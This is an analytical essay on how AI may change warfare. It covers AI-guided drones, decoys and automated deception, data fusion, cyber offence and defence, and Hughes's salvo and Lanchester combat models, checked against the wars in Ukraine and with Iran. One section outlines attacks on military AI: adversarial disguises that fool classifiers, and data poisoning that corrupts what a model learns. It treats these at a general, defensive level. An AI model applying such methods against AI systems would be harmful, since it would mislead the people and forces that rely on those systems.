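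The pilot of a small attack drone steers by video sent over a radio link, which jamming can cut just before impact. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, said Ukrainian operators had told him that average pilots hit with perhaps 15 to 20 percent of their drones and the best-trained units with 70 to 75 percent. Companies were fitting drones with AI that recognises the target and steers the last few hundred metres, in some cases up to two kilometres, without a radio link. Joshi put the hit rate of these drones at over 80 percent, after about thirty minutes of training.

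On these figures, an average pilot needs 1.25 drones per hit instead of five to seven. The best pilots gain little, so the AI mainly replaces scarce skill. The figures come from conversations with operators and developers rather than a controlled trial, and developers have an interest in reporting favorable results. But the mechanism is sound, because a jammer cannot cut a link that the drone no longer uses. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who took part in the same interview, pointed out that drones in a coordinated swarm would need to communicate, which would give the enemy something to jam again. AI-guided drones may therefore attack in large numbers without coordinating.

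AI guidance fixes only the fifth step, since someone must still find the target and get the drone close to it. AI guidance also gives the defender a new reason to use dummies, because a drone that steers by recognising an object may steer towards a good imitation.

Russia already uses decoys on a large scale against Ukraine's air defences. Since 2024, its strikes have included unarmed foam and wooden drones with a reflector that makes them look much like armed Shahed attack drones on radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms. Each decoy costs under $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends fifty times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones such as the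 Sting, which costs $2,500. Destroying a $10,000 decoy with Stings costs the defender less than the decoy cost the attacker, as long as it takes fewer than four.

Deception can also take far fewer resources than that. In January 2025 Maurin was serving in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, where nobody knew whether Ukrainian forces still held a certain trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, Maurin pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help. The call revealed who held the position when, two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner.

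That trick fooled people. Maurin, who now runs a decoy company, calls a similar effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and accepts that a system trained on confirmed fakes will learn to label them.

### Automating deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, has argued for years that AI may help the side that hides more than the side that seeks. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, asked why, if deception is so advantageous, it does not already dominate war, and answered that people have planned it haphazardly. British planners in the Second World War worked like students preparing a hoax, though they did persuade the Germans to expect the Allied invasion near Calais rather than in Normandy. Commanders have also hesitated to divert troops and equipment to a trick that is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it.

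Geist and Blumenthal proposed that AI could make deception systematic through "fog of war machines" that plan it automatically. The hider starts with an advantage in building one because it knows its own forces completely and can model how they appear to sensors, while the finder has to learn from data that is noisy, incomplete and possibly false. The machine can combine decoys, false signals and carefully arranged real equipment into a picture that makes no sense to people or software, without having to make the enemy believe any particular story. Programs that detect fakes need genuine examples for comparison, and the hider can make those hard to collect.

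Geist developed the idea in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) describes the machines as whole systems of illusion that combine AI-generated fakes, imitation signals and radar deception.

In January 2026, RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) took the argument further by asking how war would change if AI removed human thinking capacity as a limit. It considers sophisticated peers, neither of which can expect an overwhelming edge, and examines four competitions: the number of weapons versus their quality, hiding versus finding, central versus local command, and attack versus defence in cyberspace. Burdette and colleagues expect numbers to have the advantage over quality, and today's mixture of central and local command to survive.

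The assumption that both sides can do as much thinking as they want goes well beyond what any armed force can do now. It is still useful for comparing rivals with advanced AI, because it shows that information would remain scarce in hiding and finding targets even if thinking were not.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports RAND's findings on hiding. A fog of war machine would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage and generate fake radio traffic. It would also occasionally reveal real forces when that added to the confusion. RAND treats this as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the software looks for the arrangement of real and false forces that leaves the enemy most uncertain, given the decoys and time available, and keeps revising it. RAND concludes that AI may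 increase the fog of war, and that a clever hider with cheap decoys could keep a much better-resourced finder unsure where the real forces are.

### Whether finding is too hard to compute

RAND supports this conclusion partly with a claim from computer science that data fusion is "NP-hard". Data fusion means combining reports from several sensors into one picture. Suppose three sensors each report 20 vehicles. The system has to match each report from the first sensor with one from the second and one from the third, and there are (20!)², or about 6 × 10³⁶, ways to do this.

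Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe none exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

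However, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which an army may seldom meet. With only two sensors, a standard method finds the best match quickly. With three, software can immediately discard nearly all of the 6 × 10³⁶ combinations because they pair vehicles many kilometres apart. A commander also needs only a match good enough to aim by, not the best possible one. Hiders can create harder cases on purpose by crowding decoys together, so worst cases matter more against an enemy than against nature. Even so, NP-hardness doesn't imply that more computing power would fail in the cases that occur in war.

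The theory has also changed since RAND published. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

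Suppose, for illustration, that the number of steps falls from 2ⁿ to 2^√n, where *n* is the number of variables. (This is not the new algorithm's actual speed.) With 100 variables, the number of steps drops from about 10³⁰ to 1,024, but with 10,000 variables, even the faster method takes about 10³⁰ steps. So the refutation removes one reason for thinking that the difficulty of NP-hard problems must grow exponentially, but it doesn't make them fast to solve.

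Geist and Blumenthal made the more practical argument in 2019 that large-scale data fusion requires approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers and which a deceiver might learn to exploit. Every method also rests on assumptions, and wrong ones would mislead even a superintelligent AI. They reported that some analysts consider the usual methods unsound, which would mean the methods could fail even with good data. That is a serious weakness in present systems, but better methods could reduce it, and AI may help find them.

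The strongest argument for the hider is that computation cannot supply missing information. If two identical lorries enter a tunnel and come out one after the other, and no sensor covered the inside, nobody can compute which one came out first. There are only two possible answers, so the difficulty does not come from NP-hardness.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the odds that an object is real after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more often real objects produce that observation than decoys do. Suppose an area holds 10 launchers and 90 decoys, so the odds that any one object is a launcher are 1 to 9. A radar then detects a pattern that 90 percent of launchers and 30 percent of decoys produce. Launchers produce it three times as often, so the odds become 1 to 3, and the probability that the object is a launcher rises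 from 10 to 25 percent.

If the hider improves the decoys until 90 percent of them produce the pattern too, the multiplier falls to 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent. A better program can't change that with the same radar data. The finder needs a different kind of observation, perhaps of heat or of tracks on the ground. AI can help decide where to look next, but the finder still needs a sensor that can observe that place.

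### The case for a transparent battlefield

The opposing view is that sensors are becoming so numerous that armies will have nowhere to hide. Geist and Blumenthal trace it to American predictions from around the turn of the century, when Admiral Bill Owens expected that commanders would soon see everything of military significance in a combat zone. They also quote a later claim in Foreign Affairs that the world was turning into "one giant sensor". The failure of the early predictions doesn't refute the later ones, because armies now have many more sensors, as well as AI to sort through the data. According to a paper from the Australian Department of Defence, AI finds objects hidden in a cluttered background better and much faster than people do.

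More sensors make a decoy less likely to work, because it has to fool all of them. If a decoy has an independent 70 percent chance of passing as real on each of four sensors, it passes all four only 24 percent of the time. Continuous surveillance is even harder to beat, because a dummy parked down the road will not fool a drone that has followed the real launcher since it left its garage. Even Maurin, who makes decoys, accepts that concealment alone no longer protects movement on a battlefield full of sensors.

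Supporters of this view worry most about nuclear forces. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Chinese and Russian mobile missile launchers are extremely hard to locate for long enough to strike, but easy to destroy once an attacker has accurate, current positions. *AI and ISR*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer from outside the field of strategy, argues that AI is weakening concealment by finding patterns across satellite, acoustic and signals data. It accepts that countermeasures keep the change from being decisive.

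But disarming a nuclear power requires near-perfect results. Suppose it has 50 launchers, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, and an average of 2.5 launchers would survive to fire back. In a conventional battle, destroying 95 percent of the enemy's launchers would be a major success. Nuclear deterrence may therefore survive a degree of transparency that would decide a tank battle.

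Submarines are harder to find than launchers. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, offered a real but incremental improvement in detection. He found no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are survivable today. This fits Krepinevich's expectation that submarines would be able to keep hiding without a breakthrough in detection.

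The evidence suggests that finders have the advantage on open ground near a front line, where drones can watch almost continuously, and that hiders have it under the sea and in tunnels. Elsewhere, the outcome probably depends on how many different sensors can watch the same place, and for how long. Information about people's intentions may be getting worse even as pictures of the ground improve. In Tucker (2026), *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, American officials described the information environment as "much less transparent" than in the past and expected AI to make it worse.

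Geist and Blumenthal doubted that better deception would consistently favour either attackers or defenders. They foresaw a "deception-dominant world" in which countries could no longer judge the balance between attack and defence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* draws a reassuring conclusion from Geist's work, that this uncertainty may let nuclear deterrence hold because no attacker can be sure of finding every target. Geist and Blumenthal themselves expected more vigilance and insecurity, since neither side could trust the other's attempts at openness. Both effects could occur together, with governments afraid to attack but still feeling insecure.

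### Cyber offence and defence

RAND is more hopeful about defence in cyberspace. Attackers have an advantage today because they need only one flaw in the millions of lines of code that defenders have to protect. AI could begin to reverse this by helping programmers remove flaws before anyone installs the software. RAND expects this to help defenders more than attackers, because every flaw removed leaves attackers with less to exploit.

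Suppose a system has *N* flaws and an attacker has a chance *p* of finding and exploiting each one. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 1,000 flaws and a 1 percent chance for each, success is almost certain. If better programming cuts the number of flaws to 10, the chance falls to about 10 percent. But AI can also help the attacker. If it raises the chance for each flaw to 10 percent, the attacker succeeds 65 percent of the time against the same 10 flaws. Defenders gain only if they remove flaws faster than attackers get better at exploiting the ones that remain.

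In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (RAND), Sulmeyer (2026) argues that AI will help attackers by easing the shortage of human experts, which has been the main constraint on cyber operations and a reason they have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. Horowitz is more sceptical that AI will bring sudden cyber victories, because people tend to overestimate how easily a magic weapon could break into any network, and because constant attacks already test the defences of important networks.

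The two RAND publications are compatible if they describe different periods. Secure new code does not protect the old software that power grids and armed forces already run, and replacing that software takes years. Attackers can use AI against the old software immediately. In the tests of Kimi K3, the best American models turned more than three-quarters of known vulnerabilities into working attacks. The danger is therefore probably greatest before defenders have repaired or replaced old systems, and the defence that RAND hopes for would come later.

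RAND warns that the AI systems that guard a network become targets themselves, and that an enemy who takes over one may gain access to everything it protects.

### Attacks on the AI itself

Like a precision attack, an AI system can fail at several points that an opponent can exploit, including its input. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, recalls that researchers used a few strips of tape to make a driverless car misread a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour sign. Others painted a toy turtle so that software consistently classified it as a rifle. An enemy might use such methods to hide a target or, worse, to make something harmless look like one. Hughes expected better data and testing to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

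This kind of weakness can be more serious in software than in people. Human lookouts make different mistakes, so a disguise that fools one may not fool the next. If thousands of drones carry copies of the same model, one disguise may fool them all. But their owner can correct the model once and update every copy, if someone notices the failure and can still reach the drones.

An enemy can also corrupt the data from which a model learns or draws its conclusions, so that the system later makes mistakes. This is called data poisoning. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* gives the example of a system that learns from contaminated terrain data and then misreads features of the battlefield. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, treat data corruption as a possible military strategy. They note that the United States uses an AI system called Maven for targeting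 and other tasks, and that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI to support decisions. An enemy gains more from corrupting the data when an army relies more on such systems.

An attacker can't easily confirm that poisoning has worked, which is the same drawback Krepinevich saw in blinding an enemy fleet. A general whose offensive depends on the enemy's AI misreading it therefore takes a large risk.

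The remaining weaknesses are physical. A large AI model usually runs in a data centre, a big building that cannot move. It resembles the Baghdad telephone exchange more than a Scud launcher, because an attacker can locate it in advance and strike it without a real-time network. Even a country with weak sensors might therefore threaten its rival's AI if it had missiles with enough range. A unit that depends on a distant model also loses the model's help when jamming or a cut cable breaks the connection.

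Ukraine's answer to jamming also works here. Armed forces can put smaller models on the drones, ships and vehicles that need them, so that they keep working without a link. But a model that fits on a drone is far less capable than one that needs a data centre, and a lead in the largest models matters less when forces in combat cannot connect to them.

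## What equal forces do to each other in an exchange of fire

Jamming, decoys and interceptors reduce the number of weapons that arrive, but they seldom stop all of them. If two rivals have equally good weapons and equally good defences, these advantages cancel out in one standard model of combat but not in another. The results differ because one model treats fire as a steady stream and the other treats it as a burst.

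### The salvo model

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who became a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, built a model for the burst. Naval officers had worked out equations for gunnery early in the twentieth century. But a ship armed with missiles delivers much of its power at once, in a salvo meant to overwhelm the enemy's defences. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, subtracts the missiles that the defenders can shoot down from those that the attackers fire, and divides the remainder by the toughness of the ships:

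ships lost by B = (accurate missiles per A ship × A ships − interceptions per B ship × B ships) ÷ hits needed to disable a B ship

Swapping A and B in the equation gives A's losses. Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of ships present. A ship counts as lost once it can no longer fight, and sinking it would take two to four times as much ordnance. Wills (2022) describes the equations as a standard method for understanding cruise-missile combat.

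Suppose each side has ten identical ships and two hits disable a ship. The table shows what happens as the numbers of missiles and interceptions vary.

| Missiles per ship | Interceptions per ship | Each side's losses if both fire at once | Result if one side fires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 10 | It disables all ten enemy ships and loses none |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | It disables five and loses none |
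| 4 | 4 | 0 | Nothing gets through |
| 8 | 6 | 10 | It disables all ten and loses none |

In the second row, one side fires 40 missiles and the other intercepts 30, so ten get through and disable five ships. If one side fires first, the other has only five ships left to fire back. Those ships fire 20 missiles, and the first side can intercept them all because it can still stop 30. The first side can then disable the remaining five ships with a second salvo, if it still has missiles.

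In the last row, each ship fires twice as many missiles and makes twice as many interceptions as in the second. Neither side has gained an advantage, but each now loses ten ships instead of five. When the fleets are equal, each loses a fraction of its ships equal to missiles per ship minus interceptions per ship, divided by the hits needed to disable a ship. Doubling both missiles and interceptions doubles the difference between them, which doubles the losses. Adding two missiles and two interceptions per ship would have left the difference at one and the losses at five. A technology that multiplies attack and defence by the same factor therefore makes an exchange more destructive if attack already exceeded defence.

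Losses would also have stayed at five if the ships had become twice as hard to disable. Hughes called this "staying power" and thought American warships had too little of it, because navies had stopped fitting heavy armour once atomic bombs seemed to make it pointless. Krepinevich later suggested that armour and damage control might be worth more against an enemy with few long-range missiles. In the second row, disabling all ten ships takes 50 missiles, of which 30 are intercepted and 20 hit. If each ship could survive one more hit, disabling them all would take 60.

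### Scouting, readiness and where AI enters

Hughes refines the model with factors between 0 and 1. A scouting factor reduces the number of accurate missiles when the attacker does not know exactly where the enemy's ships are. A readiness factor reduces the number of interceptions when the defender is surprised or inattentive.

Small changes in these factors can have large effects. In the second row of the table, a scouting factor of 0.75 leaves 30 accurate missiles against 30 interceptions, and nothing gets through. If only one side's scouting falls that far, it loses five ships and the enemy loses none. A readiness factor of two-thirds cuts the defender's interceptions to 20, and the defender loses all ten ships. This arithmetic underlies Krepinevich's expectation that a modest loss of scouting could give the other side a disproportionate advantage.

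The same figures show that equal progress in AI can raise or lower both sides' losses. Losses rise from none to five ships each if AI raises both sides' scouting factors from 0.75 to 1, but fall from ten ships each to five if AI raises both sides' readiness from two-thirds to 1.

| Term in the model | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|
| Accurate missiles per ship | Guidance that still works under jamming |
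| Number of ships | Cheaper craft that need no crew |
| Interceptions per ship | Faster tracking, and no two ships shooting at the same missile |
| Hits needed to disable a ship | Little effect, apart from rerouting power and data around damage |
| Scouting | Combining sensor reports and recognising decoys |
| Readiness | A watch that does not tire |

Hughes also includes decoys in the model, and distinguishes those that draw missiles away before the defenders open fire from those that lure away missiles that get past the interceptors. In the second row, drawing off a quarter of the missiles early leaves 30, which the defenders can stop. Luring away a quarter of the ten that get through saves only 1.25 ships on average. AI that deceives the enemy early in an attack is therefore much more useful than AI that diverts missiles at the last moment.

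These calculations use averages. *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (Armstrong, 2005) added chance to the equations, which matters especially when weapons share software. Suppose a fleet fires 50 missiles, each with an 80 percent chance of being accurate, at ten ships that can make 30 interceptions between them. If the missiles fail independently, about 40 are accurate and about five ships are lost. But if one disguise fools either every missile or none, there is an 80 percent chance that all 50 are accurate and all ten ships are lost, and a 20 percent chance that every ship escapes untouched. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, but a commander who relies on identical AI models takes a much bigger gamble.

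The model fits AI-guided weapons better than cyberattacks. Each interceptor is used up destroying one missile, so enough missiles will exhaust the defence. A software defence that recognises an attack can block a million copies of it with little extra effort, but an attack it does not recognise may succeed everywhere at once. New methods of attack therefore matter more in cyberspace than the number of attempts. Backups and spare systems provide staying power, and a defender can add them without knowing what the next attack will be.

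### Lanchester's square law

The other model describes continuous fire. It is named after Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who worked it out during the First World War. J. V. Chase, an American naval lieutenant, had derived a version in 1902, but his paper stayed classified until 1972.

In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay (2005) derives fighting strength from a battle between *R* red units and *G* green units. Each red unit destroys *r* green units in a given time, and each green unit destroys *g* red ones, so d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating then shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also has more units that the enemy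 must destroy.

In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red's strength is 4 to green's 3, so red wins, and half its force survives.

If both sides become twice as effective, the same side wins with the same number of survivors, but the battle takes half as long.

The carrier battles of 1942 show how much a burst of fire changes this. Hughes found from that year's four big battles, in which 13 of the 23 carriers engaged were put out of action, that one carrier's aircraft could disable about one enemy carrier on average. Suppose three carriers fight two. Under steady fire, the larger side would destroy the smaller and lose the equivalent of 0.76 of a carrier. If both sides launch all their aircraft at the same time, the larger side still wins but loses two carriers. If the smaller side attacks first, it disables two of the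 three and then has the advantage. Hughes calls such a situation unstable, meaning that the stronger side can't count on winning.

### Numbers against quality

RAND's 2026 study of AI and future warfare used Lanchester's law to compare a few excellent aircraft with many adequate ones. In the example that ScienceBlog reports, one side has 300 aircraft with a ninefold advantage in lethality and the other has 950 cheaper ones. The smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the larger has 950², or 902,500. The larger force wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference between the two strengths.

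The 300 aircraft are outnumbered from the start, and they destroy 646 opposing aircraft before all 300 are lost, or just over two for each loss. They would shoot down nine for each loss only while the two sides had equal numbers.

The ninefold advantage comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly that edge in quality over the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Since the square root of nine is three, the Mustangs would have won if they outnumbered the jets by more than three to one. The RAND analysts suggest that nine to one is about as large a quality advantage as either side can expect against a sophisticated rival.

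Overcoming better aircraft with greater numbers used to be expensive. If each aircraft cost the same, the side facing a ninefold advantage in quality would have to spend three times as much as its opponent. However, RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as an uncrewed fighter resembling the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 of the cheaper aircraft would defeat 300 of the expensive ones at about two-thirds of the price. If the expensive aircraft cost $80 million each, roughly the price of an American F-35, the smaller force would cost $24 billion and the larger about $16 billion.

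Crewed fighters have long been growing less affordable. In 1979 the Pentagon official Norman Augustine found that the unit cost of a new generation had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* cites his warning that by 2054 the entire American defence budget would buy one aircraft. The buyer of an uncrewed aircraft doesn't have to pay for a cockpit, ejection seat or life support, or keep pilots in training. Armed forces could store such aircraft for years, as they do missiles.

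The calculation is much less certain than ScienceBlog suggests when it says the larger force wins "every time". The larger force breaks even at 900 aircraft and has only 50 more than that, so the smaller force would win if its quality advantage were just over ten to one. RAND's two ratios also come from different pairs of aircraft, one pair from 1945 and the other from today, and nobody has shown that a J-20 would be nine times as lethal as a Valkyrie.

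More important, the square law holds only if every aircraft can fire at the enemy throughout the battle. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) contrasts it with Lanchester's linear law, which describes a series of one-on-one duels. Under the linear law, strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers, not by numbers squared. The 300 excellent aircraft then have a strength of 2,700 against 950, and they win with about 194 left. To beat them, the side with the cheaper aircraft would need more than 2,700, at nearly twice the cost of its opponent's force.

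Real air battles probably fall between these cases, because distance, fuel and the speed of the better aircraft limit how many can fight at once. If strength grows with numbers to the power *p*, RAND's larger force wins only if *p* is above about 1.91, close to the square law's value of 2. But if both sides spend the same amount, the side with cheaper aircraft can afford 1,410 of them and wins whenever *p* is above about 1.42. RAND's main conclusion therefore depends more on the cost ratio than on the battle it used as an illustration.

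An adequate autonomous fighter also has to exist, and in ChinaTalk's interview Joshi said Britain's Royal Air Force did not expect a viable one before 2040. Horowitz thought armed forces were probably underestimating how fast the AI would improve, but might be right about how long it would take to design and build the aircraft.

### Precise mass

Horowitz calls the wider change "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers. In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he argues that the fighting in Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Middle East shows the character of war has already changed. For about 40 years, armed forces paid more and more for each precision weapon. AI, better manufacturing and the spread of basic guidance technology now let many countries buy accurate weapons for less.

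Horowitz expects cheap weapons to help expensive ones get through air defences. Iran's Shahed drone can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, though it is much less sophisticated than an American cruise missile that costs around $3 million. Large numbers of such drones can wear down the defences before the better missiles arrive.

The salvo model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the attackers in the second row of the table add 30 drones to their 40 missiles, and the defenders cannot tell them apart. The defenders stop 30 of the 70 weapons, but on average only about 17 of these are missiles. The other 23 missiles are enough to disable all ten ships, even if the drones do no damage, whereas the attackers would have disabled only five ships without the drones.

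Defenders can respond by saving their best interceptors for the missiles, but they first have to tell the missiles from the drones. AI could therefore help the defence as much by making that distinction in time as by shooting more accurately.

### What tests against real battles have found

The salvo equations describe past battles well if the analyst knows the details of the fighting. Thomas Beall, a student of Hughes, tested Hughes's gunnery and salvo equations on 14 naval battles from the two world wars and found them "a fair representation of reality". But he had to enter which ships fired and when, what they aimed at and how often they hit. Hughes concluded that no model, however detailed, could predict a battle, or reproduce one without such facts.

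Another student, Jeffrey Cares, compared the equations with 275 simulated missile battles involving about 700 ships. The results differed mainly because ships fired at the same targets, spread their hits unevenly or used more missiles than they needed. The simulation had its own rules, so it was a weaker test than a real war, but when Hughes wrote, no two fleets had fought a major missile battle.

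According to Hughes, analysts broadly agree that Lanchester's square law fits the data from ground battles poorly. Defenders gain firepower from terrain and prepared positions. Much of the value of fire also lies in keeping the enemy from moving or shooting back, so an army may take a position without killing many of its defenders. The sea has no hills or trenches, and Hughes thought the law's conditions usually held there.

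Researchers have kept testing the equations on land battles. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites studies of Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk, including several that re-examine an early claim to have verified the law. Some simulations in *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the Mana Cellular Automaton* raise similar doubts, because a larger force did not gain the advantage in losses that the square law implies. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points to a more basic problem, that the equations always give the same result from the same starting forces, while real wars are often unpredictable.

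Both models also measure success by losses. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German torpedo boats launched an attack that hit nothing, but the British commander turned his battleships away to avoid the torpedoes, and the German fleet escaped. Hughes uses this case to show a failure of his own model, which would score the attack as zero. In a long war, repairs over weeks or months could matter more than the first exchange, but the basic equations have no term for them.

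They also leave out the aims for which people fight. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that uncrewed weapons will not make war cheap or controllable, because human passions could make such wars easier to start and harder to finish. A government that loses all its drones may fight on with soldiers. RAND's 304 surviving aircraft therefore indicate who controls the sky after one battle, but not who would win the war.

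The models can still show how a change in one quantity affects the others. They support the finding that equal improvements can raise losses, because that follows from the subtraction and doesn't depend on exact numbers. They give much weaker support to forecasts of how many ships or aircraft would survive.

### Whether AI helps defenders more

*Achieving Breakthrough* (Dougherty, 2026) compares today's masses of robotic weapons with the firepower of 1914, when armies built for movement were digging trenches within months. The comparison suggests that AI will mainly help defenders, who can wait in prepared positions and need to expose much less than troops who have to leave cover to advance.

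AI could also strengthen defences against missiles. A salvo does no damage unless it contains more accurate missiles than the defenders can intercept, which is why even 40 accurate missiles do none in the third row of the table. Software that keeps every ship alert and prevents two ships from wasting shots on the same missile could move a fleet from the second row to the third.

In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) accepts that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass forces, but argues that drone swarms can make attacking viable again if commanders have a clear plan for using them. He examines how American forces might use them this way in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea.

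The salvo model supplies a mechanism for this reply. The third row assumes that the attackers spread their missiles evenly over all ten ships. If each ship can defend only itself, the attackers do better to send six missiles at each of six ships. Each of those ships shoots down four missiles and is hit by two, so six ships are lost where none was before. Hughes recognised that concentrating fire could do this, but he doubted that commanders would have enough knowledge and control to do it well. AI might provide both. The defenders' ships could respond by protecting one another, which would again let them stop all 40 missiles. That also takes rapid coordination, so AI could help either side, and the side with better links between its ships would gain more.

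Much of the disagreement comes from using "defence" for two different tasks. An army holding ground defends mostly by hitting the attackers as they move, so better sensors and guidance make it stronger. Defending a fleet, an airfield or a data centre against missiles means stopping the weapons themselves, which is harder when the attacker has better guidance. The evidence that defenders have an advantage is strongest for armies near a front line. The same improvement in AI guidance could make a country's border harder to cross and its ports and air bases easier to destroy.

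## What wars between precision-armed sides have shown

When Krepinevich described a mature precision-strike regime in 2014, he had hardly any modern battles to check his reasoning against, but two wars now provide some. Russia and Ukraine have fought each other with guided missiles and drones since February 2022, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. If analysts described the regime correctly, both wars should contain zones too dangerous to enter, and warships should keep away from hostile coasts. The fighting should drag on and use up weapons stocks, and the side better at finding targets should do better overall.

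Neither war is between equals. The war in Ukraine comes closer, because both armies have precision weapons and networks that connect them to sensors. But *Reconnaissance-Strike Tactics, Defeat Mechanisms, and the Future of Amphibious Warfare* (Friedman 2024) notes that Russia began with more advanced weapons and far more equipment, and Ukraine relies on foreign arms and intelligence. Iran has many missiles and drones but no battle network comparable to the American one.

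### The kill zone in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine use "kill zone" to mean the strip along the front where drones can find and hit almost anything that moves. It was once a couple of kilometres deep. By June 2026 it was 15 to 20 kilometres deep or more, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Kill Zone* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The art of war is undergoing a technological revolution in Ukraine* puts it at up to 25 miles (40 kilometres). The estimates probably differ because the danger fades gradually with distance.

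The depth of the strike zone matters most for supply. If a lorry has a 2 percent chance of being hit in each kilometre, it will cross a 2-kilometre zone safely 96 percent of the time, but a 20-kilometre zone only 67 percent of the time. It will complete a round trip across the 20-kilometre zone less than half the time.

This is the clearest confirmation of the no-go zone, though Krepinevich expected such a zone at sea. Troops still live in the kill zone, but they stay mostly under cover because moving is too dangerous. Ukraine has responded by sending expendable machines. Its ground robots were carrying out thousands of missions a month by mid-2026, according to a Hoover Institution analysis. A typical robot costs about $24,000, and a brigade can buy 77 for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle.

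### Warships and merchant ships

Ukraine entered the war with almost no navy. In April 2022 it sank the cruiser *Moskva*, flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, with missiles fired from the shore. It then attacked other ships with missiles and uncrewed boats full of explosives. By early 2024 Ukrainian officials said they had sunk or disabled about a third of the fleet's warships, and Russia had moved most of its larger ships from Sevastopol in occupied Crimea to Novorossiysk, further east. Krepinevich expected this of surface ships near a hostile coast.

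*Maritime Competition in a Mature Precision-Strike Regime* proposes that whole oceans will become as dangerous as the wartime Mediterranean. The Ukrainian case confirms the paper's starting point but does not test this bolder idea, because the Black Sea is much smaller than an ocean.

American warships have done better in the Red Sea, where they have faced more than 400 missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran. In *The Enduring Role of Fires on the Modern Battlefield*, Karako counts the defence as a series of tactical successes and disputes the common complaint that the navy wastes costly interceptors on cheap drones. If a drone has even a 1 percent chance of disabling a $2 billion ship, the expected loss is $20 million, so firing a $4 million interceptor at it makes sense. The number of interceptors on board is a tighter limit than their price.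 American ships can't yet reload their launchers at sea, and a launch tube that holds a cheap short-range interceptor can't also hold a better one.

Krepinevich thought that protecting merchant ships might become impractical, and the evidence so far is mixed. Iran has disrupted the Strait of Hormuz for most of the war. Yet on 4 December 2026 the US military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships, carrying 2 billion barrels of oil, out of the Persian Gulf in recent months. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* describes the escorts as largely successful but costly. Tankers were still coming under attack that day, and US forces had just destroyed a second Iranian mine-laying sea drone within a week. A rich navy can therefore keep ships moving past a weaker power's coast, but it has not restored normal passage. The escorts would be in much greater danger against a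 coastal power with China's missiles.

### What got through the defences

By Karako's account, Ukraine has stopped about 84 percent of the missiles Russia has launched at it, and has had the most trouble with short-range ballistic missiles because they are fast. At that rate, about 16 of every 100 missiles get through. A modest decline in the defences, to 68 percent, would double that number.

Russia's early strikes spread too few missiles over too many targets, and its forces were slow to attack targets after spotting them. From autumn 2022 it attacked less often but with larger salvoes. In Hughes's model, larger salvoes help because only the missiles beyond what the defenders can intercept do damage. Russia concentrated on the electricity grid, and Karako suggests that it also wanted to use up Ukraine's interceptors. These attacks force Ukraine to keep repairing power stations, but they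 have not won the war.

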